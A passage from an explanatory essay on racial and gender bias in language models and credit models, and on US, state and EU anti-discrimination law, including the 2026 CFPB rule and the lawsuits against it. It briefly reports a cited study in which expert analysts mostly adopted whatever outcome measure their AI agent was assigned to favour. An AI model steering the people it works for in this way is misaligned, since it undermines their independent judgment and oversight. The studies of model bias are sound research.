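The other study, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. In a follow-up with four of the models, the researchers separated the name, title and pronouns from descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic". The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and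 recruiter role, but the male name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Removing names and pronouns would therefore leave part of the gap in place.

Dialect still had a large effect in early 2026. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5, whether the writers of short introductions were hireable. Writing the same introduction in African American English lowered the share of "yes" answers by an average of 30.5 percentage points. The share fell in all 19 models, and the drop was significant in 14. In a separate experiment with the same models, Black names raised the share by 3.1 points.

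Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the easily spotted bias that auditors look for, such as a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily", but have left less visible bias in place. This would explain both results. However, the dialect test used only 15 pairs of introductions, which Törnberg constructed, so it is better evidence of how consistent the models are than of how large the gap would be for real applicants.

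The preference data may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give lower scores to text in African American English. It also reports that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, which is a severe group imbalance.

Attempts to remove the dialect bias have had mixed results. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three older models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gaps between dialects were generally larger when the models were shown a tweet's two dialect versions together, as might happen when they rank job applicants. The researchers then trained one model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give both versions the same scores. This narrowed the gap for some traits and widened it for others.

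### Neighbourhoods

Language models have also learned to associate zip codes with race. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to recommend zip codes to home buyers in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. For every combination of city and race tested, at least one model steered buyers towards areas with more residents of their own race. Such a model could presumably also infer an applicant's likely race from a zip code, but the study did not test that, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

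*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test on lending. It tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with large minority populations. Each model processed every application twice, once with its original neighbourhood data and once with data from a mostly White area with a similar income level. Three of the four models refused the original version significantly more often. The largest gap was for mostly Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications with the original data and 34.0% with the substituted data.

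The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents in the area, so this is less like a hidden proxy than it sounds. A lender could prevent this effect by leaving that number out. Telling the models to ignore neighbourhood demographics is a poor substitute, because it did not reliably narrow the gaps and some anti-bias prompts widened them. When a model denied both versions of an application, it also tended to list more reasons for the one from the minority area, which gives that applicant more to fix before reapplying.

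Three of these studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and found biases in opposite directions. It favoured Black names by 3.01 points in hiring, the largest such gap that Gao and colleagues found, but it rated African American English less favourably and refused more mortgages in minority areas. The studies used different tasks and different clues to race, so the cause is uncertain. Still, a lender could not have predicted the mortgage result from the hiring test.

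### Who chooses the target?

An analyst who asks a language model to build a risk model may let it choose what to predict. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested one way this choice can go wrong, when past decisions have changed the recorded outcomes.

Suppose a child-welfare office investigates 90% of the families in a high-risk group. Without help, 60% of the children would be reported again within six months, but services cut this to 10%. The group's recorded rate is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%, or 15%. If other families have a recorded rate of 20%, a model trained on all the records will rank the high-risk group as safer, and staff who trust it may stop investigating those families.

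The office needs to know the risk without an investigation, *Y*(0), and can estimate it from the families it did not investigate (*T* = 0):

$$E[Y(0)\mid X] = E[Y\mid X, T=0].$$

This works only if, among families with the same recorded features *X*, the decision to investigate was unrelated to what would have happened without an investigation. Each combination of features must also include some families who were not investigated.

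The researchers asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and job training. They varied the guidance in seven ways and repeated each request 30 times. The table shows how often the code estimated the outcome without intervention. "Context" means a plain description of how the agency would use the predictions and how its decisions might affect outcomes. The newer models are OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

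| Task | Six older models, no guidance | Five newer models, no guidance | Older models, context | Newer models, context |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Health care | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

Without guidance, even the newer models failed in 77% of the child-welfare responses and 98% of the health-care ones. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, both sets of models were correct at least 99% of the time. But an analyst who can write that prompt has already noticed the problem. Even the context prompt included the hint that an investigation might protect children.

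Responses from the newer models often explained the problem but did not deal with it in the code. In child welfare, this was true of 28 of GPT-6 Astra's 30 responses without guidance. Across the newer models, it was true of 86 of 150 responses, 63 of which included a warning that the predictions did not show the risk without intervention. It seems harsh to count all of these as failures, since the prompt had asked for a model of recorded re-referrals. An analyst could fix the code after reading the warning, but would get the wrong ranking by running it unchanged.

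The low health-care figure also matters less than it appears to. Only about 0.9% of the patients had been in the care programme, so leaving them out would barely change most predictions. In the child-welfare data, the office had investigated about half of the cases, so the same mistake would do far more damage.

The health-care task used medical cost as the outcome, the same stand-in for illness that misled American hospitals. Zhang and Coston counted code as correct if it predicted what cost would be without the programme, so the main results don't show whether a language model would object to using cost in place of illness. A side check gives limited evidence on this question. Claude Opus 4.8 linked cost to unequal access to care in 6 of 30 responses, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 4 of 30, and two other models never did.

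Analysts may not catch a bad choice either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent was randomly assigned to favour.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A lender can list the features in its loan model, delete one and retrain, but nobody can do this with a language model, because any word, spelling or turn of phrase in an application might affect the answer, alone or in combination. Auditors therefore cannot calculate how much of a racial gap a fixed set of features would bring back, or track changes in the coefficient on zip code. Removing names is not enough to hide who applicants are, since *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work with nine models in which the prose of anonymised résumés still revealed applicants' demographic identity. Auditors can instead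 change one detail and compare the answers, which is easier with text than with past loans, but they can test only the details they think of.

A language model's answer also depends on how the question is presented. An ordinary loan model gives an applicant the same score regardless of who else applies, but a language model may rate the same person differently if the prompt includes another candidate or lists that candidate first. An employer would therefore have to audit the model using the same prompts and the same way of presenting candidates that it uses in hiring.

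The name, dialect and neighbourhood tests measure whether a model treats two versions of an application alike. They cannot compare recall or calibration between groups, because there is no job performance to measure for invented applicants and no repayment record for people who were refused loans. Names could have no effect on a model's ratings, and the model could still be worse at identifying good candidates from one group. To find out, an employer would have to keep the ratings and compare them with the later performance of the people it hired, but it still wouldn't know how the people it turned away would have performed.

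## What does the law require of those who choose targets and features?

A lender that finds a gap between groups in its model's decisions must also determine whether the gap is unlawful. In the United States, a claim of disparate treatment requires that someone used a protected characteristic or deliberately chose a proxy for one. A claim of disparate impact does not require intent, but the lender can defeat it by justifying the practice.

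The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina power company required high-school diplomas and test scores for its better jobs. These kept out far more Black applicants than White ones, and the company could not show that the requirements measured ability to do the work.

Regulators applied the same logic to lending for almost fifty years. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule in which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau abandoned that test, describes how it worked. A practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful method could not reasonably meet just as well. Lawyers call such a method a less discriminatory alternative.

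The made-up lender with 1,000 borrowers in each group and a 15% threshold commits disparate treatment if it gives its model group membership, or if a manager picks zip code in order to keep group A out. If training gives zip code a large coefficient only because this lowers the loss, the concern is disparate impact, and it matters whether the lender could use other features. In one version of the example, savings explain the whole difference in default rates, so the lender could use savings instead of zip code.

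| Feature in the model | Group A refused | Group B refused | Defaults avoided | Good customers refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zip code | 80% | 20% | 180 | 820 |
| Savings | 75% | 25% | 250 | 750 |

Using savings instead of zip code narrows the gap in refusals from 60 points to 50 and improves the lender's decisions. The lender would struggle to defend using zip code unless savings data were very expensive to collect. Most real alternatives narrow the gap but reduce accuracy, and the old wording did not specify how much accuracy a lender had to give up.

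### The federal rule of 2026

The bureau's rule, published on 22 April 2026, took effect on 21 July. Under the rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no "effects test", the regulators' term for disparate impact. If training happens to produce a model that relies on zip code, the lender therefore no longer has to justify that reliance to the bureau.

The law still prohibits using a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic, but only if it was "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on that characteristic. Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination doesn't require intent, so most of the proxies they worry about would be lawful under this rule.

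A harder case is a lender that keeps a proxy because it is profitable, even after an audit shows that most of the coefficient on zip code comes from who lives there. In the 1979 case about veterans' jobs, the Supreme Court distinguished between passing a law in order to exclude women and passing it while knowing that it would exclude them. If courts read the new rule the same way, this lender is probably not liable under it.

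The word "advantaging" could also cause trouble for a lender that replaces zip code with savings to approve more of group A, because someone in group B might claim that it chose savings as a proxy. Trade groups asked the CFPB for reassurance that lenders could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. The agency declined to put this in the rule, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also left the courts to decide whether a statistical gap could ever be enough to prove disparate treatment.

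Some older requirements still apply. A credit-scoring model may use age, as long as age does not count against older applicants, but no other protected characteristic "may be used as a variable". The rule doesn't address the averaging method, which uses race only in training. Lenders whose models use age must also recheck that the scores predict default. One check the CFPB suggests is comparing delinquency rates across score bands. This would reveal poor calibration overall but not a difference between groups.

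Federal enforcement had changed before the rule did. Hinshaw's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*, a law firm's commentary, quotes an earlier report in which the bureau said it had closed the disparate-impact parts of its investigations and terminated orders based on disparate impact. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices many nonbank lenders, also stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026.

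The rule does not change other federal statutes. The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in home loans, and Congress wrote the theory into employment law in 1991. Under federal law, a bank could therefore face a disparate-impact claim over its mortgage model but not over a credit-card model with the same features.

### The dispute over the wording

In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, largely because the Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which refers to the effect of an action rather than its motive. The CFPB's main argument is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, has no comparable phrase. On whether that Act covers disparate impact, the Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied entirely on congressional committee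 reports.

Opponents point out in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs* when describing practices that discriminate without intent. A Senate report from 1976 named *Griggs* as a guide to the credit law, and in 1995 and 1997 Congress failed to pass bills that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination. The agency replies that Congress's failure to pass a bill is poor evidence of what an earlier statute means.

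The opponents have a better argument in the other half of the 2015 decision. The Court held that a second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, also reaches disparate impact, although it has no phrase about consequences. That section bans discrimination "because of" race, wording very close to the credit law's. The CFPB answers that the section has an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if the section banned only intentional discrimination. The credit law's exemptions, it says, all excuse disparate treatment. This is a real difference, but the agency acknowledges that Congress added the appraisers' exemption long after it passed the section.

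Opponents also rely on a provision that makes punitive damages depend partly on the extent to which a lender's violation was intentional. They infer that some violations must be unintentional. The agency thinks the provision may refer to degrees of intent. Neither reading is needed, because the law also requires lenders to notify applicants of their decisions by a deadline, which a lender can easily miss by accident.

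Courts have given little guidance on whether the credit law allows disparate-impact claims. By the agency's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims and two have assumed they exist without deciding the question. None of the four analysed the law's text in detail, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the issue.

The CFPB says that fear of liability under the old test pushes lenders to balance their decisions by race, which may be unconstitutional, and could discourage them from using AI models to widen access to credit. The National Fair Housing Alliance and its fellow plaintiffs reply that the agency has not produced a single example of racial balancing in five decades. They say that removing an unjustified barrier helps all borrowers without disadvantaging anyone.

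Neither description fits the made-up lender. If it replaces zip code with savings, it bases no decision on anyone's race, though it needs data on race to notice the gap. But the switch takes loans away from 350 people in S who have no savings and gives them to 350 savers in N. Overall, 50 more members of group A get loans and 50 fewer members of group B do.

### The lawsuits

On 27 May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance sued in federal court in Washington, along with Rise Economy, a Californian non-profit, and BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that test lenders' models for bias. Besides their argument about the statute, they say that the agency allowed only 32 days for comments, over Thanksgiving, and that its acting director holds the post unlawfully. The two companies also say they have lost work as lenders cut back on testing. They have an interest in saying so, but their claim is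 some of the only evidence so far of how lenders have reacted.

The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. It predicts an appeal whoever wins and says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the agency.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second case in the federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. It challenges the same three changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs. The rule ends disparate-impact claims, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and stops for-profit lenders from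 using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

Unless the Massachusetts court acts sooner, the rule will probably stay in force well into 2027. Borrowers can still argue in court that the agency has misread the statute, since judges have the final say on what it means. But the statute protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender could use that defence for any model it ran while the rule was in force.

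### What the states enforce

State law now matters more for loans other than mortgages. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in lending, housing, employment, education and health care, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

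The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. It argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This objection is strong against separate thresholds for each racial group, but much weaker against replacing one neutral feature with another that predicts default better. A lender may not always find such a feature.

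Some states set out the checks in more detail for insurers. In 2024 New York's Department of Financial Services issued a circular on insurers' use of AI and of outside data about consumers, such as shopping or web-browsing records. An insurer is expected to check first whether its underwriting or pricing has a disproportionate effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate and fair reason for the effect, and then for a less discriminatory alternative. This is essentially the sequence the federal bureau abandoned for credit, except that the insurer works through it before anyone sues. The insurer also can't rely only on a vendor's assurance that the model is fair.

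A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly through their use of outside data and models. An insurer violates it if its model uses data that correlate with a protected characteristic and this leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for a group defined by that characteristic, beyond what the data's link to losses and costs can justify. Regulations that first covered life insurance, and later car and health insurance, require insurers to keep an inventory of such data and models and document how they test them.

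The reference to losses matters because Black drivers in Washington, D.C., paid more than their driving records would predict but less than their claims would. An insurer with similar figures in Colorado could argue that its prices reflected losses. A critic could answer that an average loss ratio does not justify each feature in the model.

### A student lender and its college default rates

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general about its lending models. One challenged feature was the "cohort default rate" of the college an applicant had attended. The US government calculates this rate as the share of a college's federal student-loan borrowers who default within about three years of starting repayment.

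The attorney general alleged that the feature penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, because they were more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates. Like a zip code, the feature penalises careful borrowers for other people's defaults.

This was a claim of disparate impact, since nobody alleged that Earnest chose the feature to exclude Black applicants. Earnest would naturally have argued that the college rate helps to predict default. The attorney general could then have asked how much it adds once the model has the applicant's own income, debts and payment history. People who refinance a student loan have usually left college and started work, so a lender can learn a good deal about them directly. Earnest could have answered that question by training the model with and without the college rate, then comparing accuracy and approval rates for each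 group. But the attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact.

The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had trained models on its underwriters' discretionary decisions, which makes human approval the target instead of repayment. Any bias in those decisions would have passed into the labels. Another allegation was that Earnest had a rule that automatically refused certain applicants because of their immigration status. Such a rule is closer to disparate treatment, and finding it doesn't require statistics.

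The settlement requires Earnest to set up a system for testing its models and controlling their risks. Because the settlement ended the case without a trial, no court decided whether using the college default rate was unlawful or published figures on how much it contributed to the gap. The state had relied on its own consumer-protection law as well as the federal credit law. Under the 2026 rule, the federal claim about college default rates would need proof of intent, so a similar case would now depend on state law.

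### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An alternative that works as well and does less harm is evidence that the rule was not necessary. For loans and other services, EU directives cover race, ethnic origin and sex. They cover religion, age, disability and sexual orientation only in employment, though national laws often go further.

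The EU's Court of Justice applied these ideas in a 2015 case about electricity meters. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not read them, and below two metres elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The court held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had acted because of the residents' ethnic origin. Otherwise it could be indirect discrimination, and the Bulgarian court would have to decide whether the high meters were necessary.

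The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and was not Roma. The court held that she could still rely on the ban, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours. On that reasoning, the 200 members of group B who live in N might be able to challenge the lender's use of zip code, even though their group benefits from it overall.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for the makers of "high-risk" systems. Such systems include models for credit scoring, recruitment, and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not car insurance. Article 10 requires makers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, a duty that would apply to a stand-in target.

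To look for bias, a maker may need data on race or health, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The EU AI Act lets makers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A lender retraining its model every year might therefore have to collect the data again each time. Sex and age are not in the restricted category, so auditing for bias on those is simpler.

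As adopted, the Act applied these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. It also proposed letting makers and users of other AI systems process sensitive data to correct bias. Companies should check the amended text before relying on the original date or limits. The ban on indirect discrimination applies regardless of these changes.

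### What a modeller has to test or write down

The table compares the main duties. "Unintended gap" means a difference between groups that nobody sought.

| Law or guidance | Can an unintended gap be unlawful? | What the modeller tests or records |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law under the 2026 rule | No | Reasons for refusing applicants; continued accuracy, if the model uses age |
| US housing and employment law | Yes, if unjustified | No fixed test, but evidence of business need and of alternatives helps in court |
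| New York insurance circular | Yes, if unjustified | Effects on groups, the reason for them, and the search for alternatives |
| Colorado insurance law | Yes, beyond what losses justify | An inventory of outside data and models, and how the insurer tests them |
| EU discrimination law | Yes, if unjustified | No fixed test, but the company has to show necessity if someone proves a disadvantage |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The Act leaves this to discrimination law | Assumptions about the data, checks for bias, the aim of the optimisation, and accuracy for particular groups |

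American regulators focus on features and the resulting decisions. The EU's AI Act also covers how developers build a model, because it requires them to document what they designed the system to optimise. A lender would have to describe its target and probably its loss function, which someone auditing only approval rates might never see.

A company can explain its choice of target in writing and still choose a bad one. The maker of the American hospital tool could have written that medical bills represent patients' need for care, and many readers would have accepted it. None of these laws expressly requires a company to check its target against a separate measure.
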